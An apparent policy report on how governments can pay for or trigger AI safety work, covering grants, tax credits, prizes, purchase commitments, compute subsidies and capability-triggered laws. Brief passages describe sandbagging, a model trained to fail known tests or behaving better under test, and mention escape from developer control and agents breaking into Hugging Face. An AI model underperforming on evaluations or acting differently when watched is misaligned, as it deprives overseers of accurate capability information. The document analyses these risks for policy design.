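Liability, audits and licences make carelessness expensive, but a government can also pay developers to take care. If a safety study costs $50 million, a $60 million fine for skipping it gives a developer the same incentive as a $60 million payment for completing it. The fine costs taxpayers nothing, while the payment costs them $60 million, which covers the study and leaves the developer with $10 million.

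Paying for safety work makes more sense when much of the benefit goes to companies that did not fund it. Suppose a new way to detect deception in models costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $6 million. The total savings are $30 million, but no developer will spend $10 million to save $6 million. A grant of just over $4 million would make the project worthwhile for one of them. Fining companies for not doing the research would not work, because no official can prove that a company failed to discover something. Trout suspects that companies do too little exploratory research of this kind, such as work on systems that are safe by design, because rivals can copy the results and most of the cost comes at the start.

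Payment can also help when nobody can trace harm to its source. If criminals use a stolen model for thousands of small frauds, the victims won't know whom to sue, but a government can still pay for better protection against theft. It has to pay for the precaution itself, because a bonus for causing no harm would also go to careless developers whose harm nobody had traced.

Penalties may also drive companies away, as strict fines can in Tsoy's model. Subsidies avoid this but can attract new developers. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety falls as the number of teams grows.

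Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, added rewards and punishments to their earlier simulation of an AI development race. Safe developers could slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting its misconduct, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either choice also slowed the developer that made it. When everyone would have gained from safety but nobody chose it, punishment usually reduced unsafe development at least as much as rewards did. When the risk was low enough for haste to benefit the racers, effective punishment held back useful work, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards safer while a technology's danger is unknown, and punishment more effective once the danger is clearly high.

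In this simulation, rivals provide the rewards, not a government. Developers that gave rewards stayed rare because safe developers that accepted rewards and gave none did better. This is a good reason for a government to pay for the rewards instead. The low-risk result is less useful for policy because it again leaves out harm to people outside the race.

Rewards are also easier to pass into law than penalties. By Olson's reasoning, companies will lobby for a subsidy, while few taxpayers will notice their share of the cost. The same imbalance makes a wasteful subsidy hard to end. Protection from lawsuits is a reward too, although victims bear the cost instead of taxpayers.

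| Reward | What the government pays for | What officials check | How recipients can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Planned research | The proposal, then the results | Propose work they would have done anyway |
| Tax credit | Money a company has spent | The company's accounts | Relabel ordinary work as safety work |
| Prize | The best result | Scores in a contest | Tune an entry to the scoring |
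| Advance purchase commitment | A future product | Whether it meets a specification | Meet the specification but not its purpose |
| Subsidised computing power | Time on chips | How much they use, and for what | Move their own chips to other work |
| Procurement condition | A product the government needs | Whether the supplier meets the condition | Sell everyone else a less safe version |

### Research grants

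Grants suit research whose results nobody can specify in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 it awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund had over £27 million, and the grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

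OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also support the project. Sharing the cost partly solves the problem of rivals copying the results, because each company pays for only part of a discovery that all of them can use. Their funding also makes the project somewhat dependent on companies whose products the researchers may criticise.

In February the government promised a second round that summer. The institute later said on its website that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Interruptions like this are a weakness because a university can't easily build a research team for a problem that may take years if it doesn't know whether there will be another round.

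Reviewers can judge whether a proposal is good, but they can't observe what the applicant would have done without the money. A laboratory that already studies how models work could describe its existing plans as alignment research, collect a grant and spend its own funds on something else.

### Tax credits

A tax credit lets the developer choose which research to do. This has some advantages, because developers know more about their own models than officials do. But the government then relies on the developer to say which spending was for safety.

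For example, a developer that spends $100 million a year on safety might report $120 million in response to a 20 percent tax credit. The credit would cost the government $24 million, or $1.20 for each added dollar of reported spending. If half the increase is ordinary work relabelled as safety, only $10 million is new safety spending, and each dollar of it costs the government $2.40. Of the $24 million, $22 million then goes to spending that would have happened anyway.

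The government could instead give the credit only on spending above $100 million. If the developer responded the same way, the credit would cost $4 million, or 40 cents for each dollar of real additional spending. But if the government reset the baseline each year to the previous year's spending, a developer that spent more now would find it harder to earn the credit later. The scheme would also favour developers that had neglected safety, because all their spending would count as new.

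Evidence from China suggests that relabelling can be a serious problem. The government there gave large tax cuts to firms whose research spending passed a threshold. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found that reported research rose significantly, but that relabelled expenses made up 24.2 percent of all reported research, compared with about 8 percent in the example above. Firms near the threshold had an unusually strong reason to relabel, since a little more reported research could earn them a large tax cut. A credit without a threshold might therefore lead to less relabelling.

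Tax incentives could also do less for AI safety than for ordinary research, because tax inspectors would have to separate safety research from other AI research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that inspectors can detect and measure computing power but will find it harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. Some projects are both, so a developer that trains a model to follow instructions more reliably could honestly claim the whole cost as safety work.

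The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, lists tax credits among the incentives that could encourage companies to strengthen society's defences. A credit for AI developers would be easiest to check if it covered only payments to outsiders, such as independent evaluators or security testers, because inspectors could compare claims with the outsiders' invoices. But such a credit would exclude most of the research that developers do themselves.

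### Prizes and deposits

If research fails, taxpayers bear the cost under a grant, while contestants bear it under a prize. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of the AI Cyber Challenge, in which leading AI companies worked with the US government on AI systems that secure critical software.

Software security suits a contest because organisers can plant flaws in a program and count how many each entry finds and repairs. Contestants may prepare for the kinds of flaws they expect, so organisers need to keep the test secret and vary it. Organisers have no similar way to measure how well a model's goals match its developer's intentions.

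Prizes also work better for cheap attempts than for expensive ones. If 20 equally good teams compete for $10 million, each wins $500,000 on average. A team that cares only about the money won't spend more than that, so the prize would attract programmers with a clever idea but not a research project that costs $50 million. The government can require winners to publish their methods so that every developer benefits.

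*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests a reward based on a model's safety record after release. The developer would pay a deposit, and the government would return it with interest after a set period if the model had caused no safety problems. Many bottle recycling schemes also use refundable deposits.

A deposit is partly a fine that the developer pays in advance. If a developer deposits $100 million for two years at 5 percent interest, it gets back about $110 million if nothing goes wrong. If it could have earned 5 percent elsewhere, the interest is not a reward, and the developer's incentive is to avoid losing the deposit. Since the government already has the money, the developer can't escape the penalty by going bankrupt. But a developer that hides an accident also gets its money back, so the scheme would need a strict duty to report incidents and a clear definition of a safety problem.

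### Buying a product before it exists

In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set price for a product that doesn't exist yet, provided it meets a specification. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) describes this as a solution to a hold-up problem. Once a company has paid for its research and its factory, a powerful buyer can bargain the price down until it barely covers the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this won't invest, so the buyer makes a binding promise about the price beforehand.

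In February 2007 the Gates Foundation and the governments of Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway and Russia pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. It was killing more than half a million children a year, according to Invest in Results. The donors set standards for safety and effectiveness in advance and guaranteed a relatively high price for early doses of any vaccine that met them.

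In March 2009 GlaxoSmithKline won European approval for its vaccine. It soon opened a $411 million plant in Singapore that could make 300 million doses a year (Snyder, 2011). By 2020 companies had developed three vaccines, and more than 150 million children had received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020, *Advance Market Commitments*).

Not all of those lives were saved because of the commitment. Its designers chose pneumococcus as a test case partly because the new vaccines were already close to market, so the programme is better evidence that a purchase commitment can speed up production than that it can lead to an invention. In their later paper, Kremer and colleagues find that the best design for a commitment depends heavily on how far the product has developed.

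The donors also had an unusually clear idea of what they wanted. They could name the disease and the strains that mattered in poor countries, and independent regulators already knew how to test a vaccine. A vaccine that passed would work in much the same way in a clinic as it had in the trial.

Britain has used the same method for AI chips. Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, offered to buy chips that met set performance standards, and modelled the offer on the government's purchases of Covid vaccines, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the commitment from £100 million to £150 million. In December the government awarded £146.8 million to three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026). Their chips will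 go into a £750 million public supercomputer.

These contracts are worth more than five times the Alignment Project's first round, and they pay for performance rather than safety. One reason to buy chips this way is that engineers can measure how fast a chip runs a model and how much electricity it uses. The hardware plan also includes £18 million for research on hardware security, including some on preventing the memory errors that hackers exploit.

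A government could write a similar specification for parts of AI safety. It might promise to buy a chip that resists a defined list of attacks, or a tool that finds 95 percent of the faults testers have hidden in a set of models. It could not sensibly promise to buy "a safe model", because there is no agreed test for one, criminals would look for methods the specification left out, and a capable model might behave better during a test than afterwards. Many safety methods are also at a much earlier stage than the pneumococcal vaccines were in 2007. For now, grants are a better way to pay for that research, and purchase commitments should wait until somebody can say what the finished product has to do.

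### Government as a customer

Governments also buy AI for their own use. In August 2026 Britain launched a £100 million scheme to buy new technology from British AI startups. One of its first four competitions, with the National Cyber Security Centre, is for ways to test the security and resilience of AI agents (UK government, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*). Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, and companies keep the intellectual property (Sovereign AI, *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups*, 2026).

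Of the £5.1 million in first contracts, Arondite received £3.1 million for AI that works in difficult frontline conditions, and Doubleword received £2 million to make models cheaper to run, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026). Neither contract was for agent security, though money for it may still follow. By December the scheme had grown to £180 million, and a second round was due to open on December 7, according to Wraight's *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (2026).

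Letting companies keep their intellectual property gives them a reason to turn a prototype into a product. But other developers may then have to pay for a useful safety tool or do without it. A government that wanted every developer to use the tool could pay more for the right to publish it.

A government can also attach safety conditions to purchases it would make anyway. It could refuse to buy from any developer that had not let an independent evaluator test its models. If government contracts bring a developer $200 million in profit a year, the developer will accept a condition that costs $50 million a year but not one that costs $300 million. The condition should apply to every model the developer sells, or the developer could sell a tested model to the government and an untested one to the public.

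This leverage depends on the government's willingness to go without the product. A ministry that can choose among five suppliers can insist on its terms, but this is much harder for an army that has built its systems around one company's model, and the company will know that the army depends on it.

### Whether cheaper computing power makes AI safer

Safety researchers outside the large developers often can't afford enough computing power. The Alignment Project launched with £5 million in Amazon cloud credits for them, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Some companies offer credits directly. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models with public weights.

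Giving computing power to the developers themselves is riskier. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or its own use. Suppose a developer devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, and the government gives it an amount equal to another 2 percent for the same purpose. The developer could then move 2 percent of its own computing power from safety to making models more capable. Safety research would stay the same size, and the public would have paid to speed up the race. To prevent this, the government could require the developer to maintain its own safety spending, but inspectors would again have to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable.

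Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, analyse what happens when computing power becomes cheaper for developers in a race. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning, and more safety raises the chance of avoiding a disaster. Performance grows with the computing power spent on it raised to the power β, and safety with the computing power spent on it raised to the power α. Better performance also makes safety harder to achieve, and θ is the strength of this effect.

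If a developer doubles its computing power for both purposes, this multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 2 to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 9 to 1, a 10 percent chance of disaster. Doubling both then lowers that chance to about 8.5 percent if θ is 0.5, but raises it to about 11.7 percent if θ is 1.5.

Jensen and colleagues find the same dividing line when two identical developers choose how to split their computing power. Cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. They solved the model for many sets of numbers but did not prove the results in general. Nobody has a reliable estimate of θ for advanced AI, so a government that makes computing power cheaper for every developer can't know whether it is making AI safer.

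Subsidising only one developer can improve safety, but only if the subsidy is so large that rivals can't compete. The developer can then put most of its effort into safety. A smaller subsidy can make matters worse, because the other developers do less safety work to keep up. Even a large subsidy works only if the developer has no other reason to hurry. Few governments would want to give one company that much power over the technology.

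Subsidising the more careful developer is also not always best. In the model, this reliably helps only if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If their views of the difficulty differ only a little, the subsidy often reduces safety. If the careful developer is simply more afraid of a disaster, subsidising its reckless rival can be better, because the rival then feels less pressure to hurry.

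These results concern a discount on all computing power. A subsidy for safety work alone makes safety cheaper relative to performance, so it is less likely to backfire. But if developers can label any work as safety research, the subsidy becomes a general discount, with the risks that Jensen and colleagues describe.

The objection that paying for safety speeds up AI development is strongest against tax credits and free computing power for the leading developers. It is weaker against grants to outside researchers, although developers can use the findings to make their models more capable.

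A developer could also expand its safety research without adding chips, by diverting computing power from its customers. In Gan's model, this does not change when more capable models arrive. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received while AI is automating AI research, and the developer does more of the safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent (again an assumption from a scenario) to 51 percent. A government could compensate the developer for the lost sales, which are easier to estimate than how much of the spending in its accounts is for real safety research.

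## Laws and institutions built to act before harm

Governments act late for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another. A legislature that knows what to do but takes six years to do it needs a faster procedure, and more research would hardly help. If nobody knows what a safe model looks like, officials need better information first. Officials who expect to leave office before the harm occurs need a reason to care about it now. If public attention lasts only a few weeks, someone needs to have a bill ready before it begins.

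### Rules that officials can change quickly

The usual answer to slow legislation is delegated rule-making, in which the legislature sets the goal in a statute and an agency fills in and revises the details. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission change the Act's computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. In California, a state department has to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

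Delegation is slow in the United States because an agency normally has to publish a draft rule, collect comments, answer the important ones and then defend the final version in court. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. If Congress wants an agency to keep revising its rules for AI, it has to say so plainly in the statute.

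Legislators can also require themselves to review a law. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 2* describes sunset clauses, under which a rule expires on a set date, and sunrise clauses, which delay its start until certain conditions hold. A sunset clause would have brought the Delaney Clause back to Congress long before 1996.

But an expiry date also means that a law's supporters must win a vote to keep it, whereas an ordinary law stays in force unless its opponents win a vote to repeal it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. AI developers would probably find it easier to stall a renewal than to win a repeal. For safety duties, a compulsory review seems better than an expiry date, because the rule stays in force if legislators do not act on the review.

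Expiry dates make more sense for concessions to industry. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, for example, would have overridden state laws for three years, after which the states would have recovered their powers if Congress did nothing. The limit did not satisfy Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes him saying a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

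### Standards that start out voluntary

Soft law is another way to avoid slow procedure. It consists of guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that courts can't directly enforce. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant argues that soft law is quick to write and easy to revise, that it can cross borders, and that people can drop whatever doesn't work. He recalls that some participants in discussions about nanotechnology 15 years earlier insisted on binding law, yet in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology. This example shows how slow legislation can be, but it doesn't show that the delay did harm.

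One objection to soft law is that it lacks force. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were met. Margan adds that companies can pretend to comply, as some did when they exaggerated their environmental records.

Soft law works better when someone outside the programme can punish a breach. Leading scientific journals, for example, require stem cell researchers, whose careers depend on publishing, to show that they followed agreed standards. AI developers don't depend on journals, but they need insurance and face lawsuits. Marchant notes that insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore a standard, and that courts can hold companies liable for harm caused by ignoring a well-established one. Since courts often judge a company by what the rest of its industry does,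 a voluntary standard that most developers follow could raise the legal minimum for all of them without a new statute.

Marchant admits that soft law works least well for guidelines that reduce profits. Those guidelines matter most for advanced AI, because developers will do profitable safety work anyway. In the two-firm example, a careful firm gains 22 by hurrying while its rival stays careful. A voluntary code will hold only if a firm that breaks it loses more than that in customers, insurance or reputation.

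Voluntary standards can still give legislators something to copy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and companies then published safety frameworks (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). About 19 months after the summit, California's law made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI.

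The compulsory frameworks also kept the weaknesses of the voluntary ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that the frameworks' danger thresholds are largely qualitative, and SB 53 lets each developer choose its own, so the thresholds can remain vague under the law.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators who don't know whether or when a danger will appear can pass a trigger-based rule, which imposes a duty once somebody observes a specified capability or incident. They then have to agree on how to respond to the danger, but not on when it will arrive.

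Developers already apply the idea of acting before harm in what they call if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) defines these as promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay deployment if those protections aren't ready.

According to the Carnegie Endowment primer of September 2024, even the most powerful models could not yet pose catastrophic risks. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a danger threshold. A trigger that a legislature enacted in 2024 would have burdened developers very little at first and could have taken effect within about a year.

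#### Choosing what to measure

Most triggers in today's laws are based on how much computing power a developer uses for training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that measuring capabilities directly would be better, but that people often discover what a model can do only after its training or release. Officials can know beforehand how much computing power the training will use.

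The computing power used in training is a less complete guide to a model's abilities than it used to be, because developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power to produce each one. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that researchers have clearly identified this loophole but that the law barely addresses it.

A fixed numerical threshold also goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead covers any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This threshold updates automatically, but it would cover fewer systems when progress slowed and more when it sped up. It could also miss a specialised biology model that scores poorly on general tests.

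#### A worked example

Suppose a law is meant to restrict models that could help untrained people make a biological weapon. Government evaluators can't test that directly, so they ask volunteers to plan a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. Half of the volunteers can use the model, and the rest can use only a search engine. If the model raises the success rate by more than 20 percentage points, the law requires the developer to protect it against theft and not release it until its safeguards pass another test.

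Suppose 10 percent of volunteers succeed without the model and 20 percent succeed with it. The measured rise of 10 points is below the 20-point threshold, but with 40 volunteers in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −5 to 25 points, so the true effect could well be above the threshold. With 400 in each group, the interval is about 5 to 15 points.

The law therefore has to specify what happens when the result is unclear. If officials must prove that the rise is above 20 points, an unclear result lets the developer release the model, so the developer benefits from keeping tests small. If the developer must rule out such a rise, an unclear result blocks the release, so the developer has a reason to pay for a larger test. The burden of proof affects the developer's incentives at least as much as the threshold does. Putting the burden on the developer has the same drawback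 as drug approval, because it delays harmless models during testing.

Officials also need warning before a model reaches the main threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that developers report capabilities at a level below the one where the risk becomes unacceptable. Here, the law might require a report once the measured rise reached 10 points. The paper is about a government-led project, but the same reasoning applies to private developers. The paper also shows why a law can't simply adopt the companies' own thresholds. By mid-2025, only xAI's framework named the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities, and xAI had not decided which scores would require a response.

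The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October sets a very different condition for government action. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

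This trigger applies late because it requires harm to be "imminent." A model could give thousands of people a dangerous skill months before anyone planned an attack, and officials might have trouble showing that any particular harm was close. The reporting deadline is also easy to postpone, because the 72 hours begin only when the evaluator finishes the evaluation. A trigger based on a measured capability would apply earlier and be harder to dispute.

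#### How to evade a trigger

A developer could train a model to fail a known test without removing the dangerous ability. It could also submit the model before connecting it to the tools that make it most useful. Evaluators can make both harder by keeping the questions secret and testing again after major changes. If testing is required only at release, a developer can avoid it by using the model internally, so the test has to come before internal use too.

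A later government could disable the rule without repealing it, by leaving the evaluators' jobs vacant or never deciding which test to use. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, even while President Biden's order was in force, companies never had to perform specific evaluations or report particular capabilities.

One protection is to reverse the default. For instance, the law could treat a model as having crossed the threshold if nobody has tested it within 60 days of its submission. Developers would then want the testing agency to have enough staff. A hostile government could still raise the threshold from 20 points to 60, but it would have to do so openly.

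### Offices for future generations

Better information won't help much if officials have no reason to look beyond the next election. A few governments have given somebody the job of looking further ahead.

| Body | Powers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, under a 2015 act | Reviews public bodies and makes recommendations, which they must follow or publicly explain why not | Survived the change from the first commissioner to the second |
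| Committee for the Future, Finland, since 1993 | Drafts parliament's reply to the government's report on the future | Permanent since 2000 |
| Commission for Future Generations, Israel, created in 2001 | Could demand information, comment on bills and ask for time to do so | Inactive after 2006, abolished in 2010 |
| Office of Technology Assessment, United States, created in 1972 | Studied technologies for congressional committees | Closed in 1995 |

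The Welsh commissioner's best-known success is the cancellation of a planned relief motorway around Newport. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, argued against the road, and the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019, although a planning inspector had recommended building it. Drakeford cited the cost and the environmental damage, so it's hard to tell how much difference the commissioner made. The commissioner can't fine or overrule public bodies, which limits what the office can achieve but also gives ministers little reason to abolish it.

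Finland's committee consists of 17 members of parliament, so legislators don't see it as an outside rival. It can spot a subject early. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, its members questioned the language model GPT-3 at a hearing. But it rarely handles bills, and it had no direct way to turn that interest into law.

Israel's commissioner, a retired judge named Shlomo Shoham, had more influence over legislation. He could in practice hold up a bill by asking for enough time to prepare an opinion. Members of the Knesset complained about the cost and about interference in their work. When his term ended in 2006, they did not replace him.

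Such bodies can be closed even when they have little power. The Office of Technology Assessment could not delay anything, but a new Republican majority in Congress cut off its money in 1995 to reduce Congress's own spending. The office addressed lawmakers' ignorance as much as their short horizons, and it produced around 750 studies under a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Some members thought it duplicated other agencies' work or leaned to the left, and many of its studies took more than a year, which was too slow for some votes. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it again.

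Few people lost anything right away when the Israeli and American bodies closed, so legislators could remove them and lose almost no political support.

Independent central banks are much harder to close. Governments are tempted to cut interest rates before an election because the short boom comes first and the inflation later, so many legislatures have handed the decision to a central bank. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no measurable loss of growth. This may be partly because countries that dislike inflation also tend to protect their central banks. Investors help protect them too, because a government's borrowing costs can rise the same day it interferes with its central bank.

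An AI safety agency would have no such defenders in the bond market. It would also lack a clear target like a central bank's. Anybody can compare inflation with a goal of 2 percent, but no monthly figure measures the risk that a model will escape its developer's control. Legislators who can't tell whether an agency is succeeding will be less willing to leave it alone. They might still give it independence over a narrow task, such as deciding whether a model passed a test that the law requires.

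Such bodies also face a democratic objection. Today's majority has no better right to decide than the majority in ten years' time, and an unelected commissioner who represents future people can't ask them what they want. They might wish that their ancestors had accepted more risk and cured more diseases. This is a strong argument against giving a commissioner a veto, but a weak one against the Welsh arrangement, where elected officials can reject the advice as long as they explain why. Irreversible harm also binds later voters more tightly than any statute could, which justifies special protection against it, but doesn't justify giving a commissioner a say over ordinary decisions about roads and schools.

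### Bills ready before anyone wants them

Political interest in AI safety can disappear within months. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with the Paris meeting in early 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone advises people to draft blueprints for regulation that can't pass today, so that the blueprints are ready when an incident or a startling new capability revives interest. This advice follows from Kingdon's account of policy windows.

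Rules written in advance may describe the wrong technology. Leicht argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that nobody knows enough about superintelligent systems, or about the governments that will face them, to write useful rules for them now. He thinks most of the specific proposals so far have turned out not to apply. Legislators have made this mistake with much simpler technology. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of a 1992 law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

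Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build up their ability to regulate and put off most restrictive rules until the need is clear. They would spend almost without limit on this ability, because they think even a 5 percent chance of improving how such an important technology arrives justifies the cost. That argument goes too far, because it would justify nearly any harmless programme and so cannot help a ministry choose between them. Their argument about timing is stronger, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, and a government cannot do either in the few weeks after a disaster.

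A bill drafted in advance can also be weak, which was Hashim's complaint about Anthropic's draft. People who want stronger rules therefore have reason to draft their own, if only because others will have bills ready.

Some parts of a bill go out of date much more slowly than others. A right of appeal, protection for whistleblowers and a power to inspect a developer's records should still make sense several model generations later, but a list of tests may not. Advocates can write the longer-lasting provisions in full and let an agency supply those likely to date sooner, such as the tests.

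The SAFE AI Act draft shows how much a technology can change before a law takes effect. Representative Sara Jacobs describes the draft as "built to adapt as the technology changes", according to her office, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Anthropic released Fable in early June 2026 and an updated version about five months later, in November. At that rate, a developer would release three more updates before most of the act applied.

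An update isn't always a new generation, but looking back 18 months gives a similar impression. If Congress had passed such a law in June 2025, most of it would take effect in December 2026. Its drafters would have finished before anyone had seen Mythos and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A duty to report incidents would still be useful, but a fixed list of safety tests would probably already need rewriting.

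A long delay before a law takes effect also gives opponents another chance to fight it, as the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties showed. If Congress passed the SAFE draft in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028, a month after a presidential election.

Until testing began, the Commerce Secretary would also have less evidence for using the draft's emergency powers. Congress could shorten that delay by starting incident reports and evaluators' access immediately, since only the safety standards need the 18 months.
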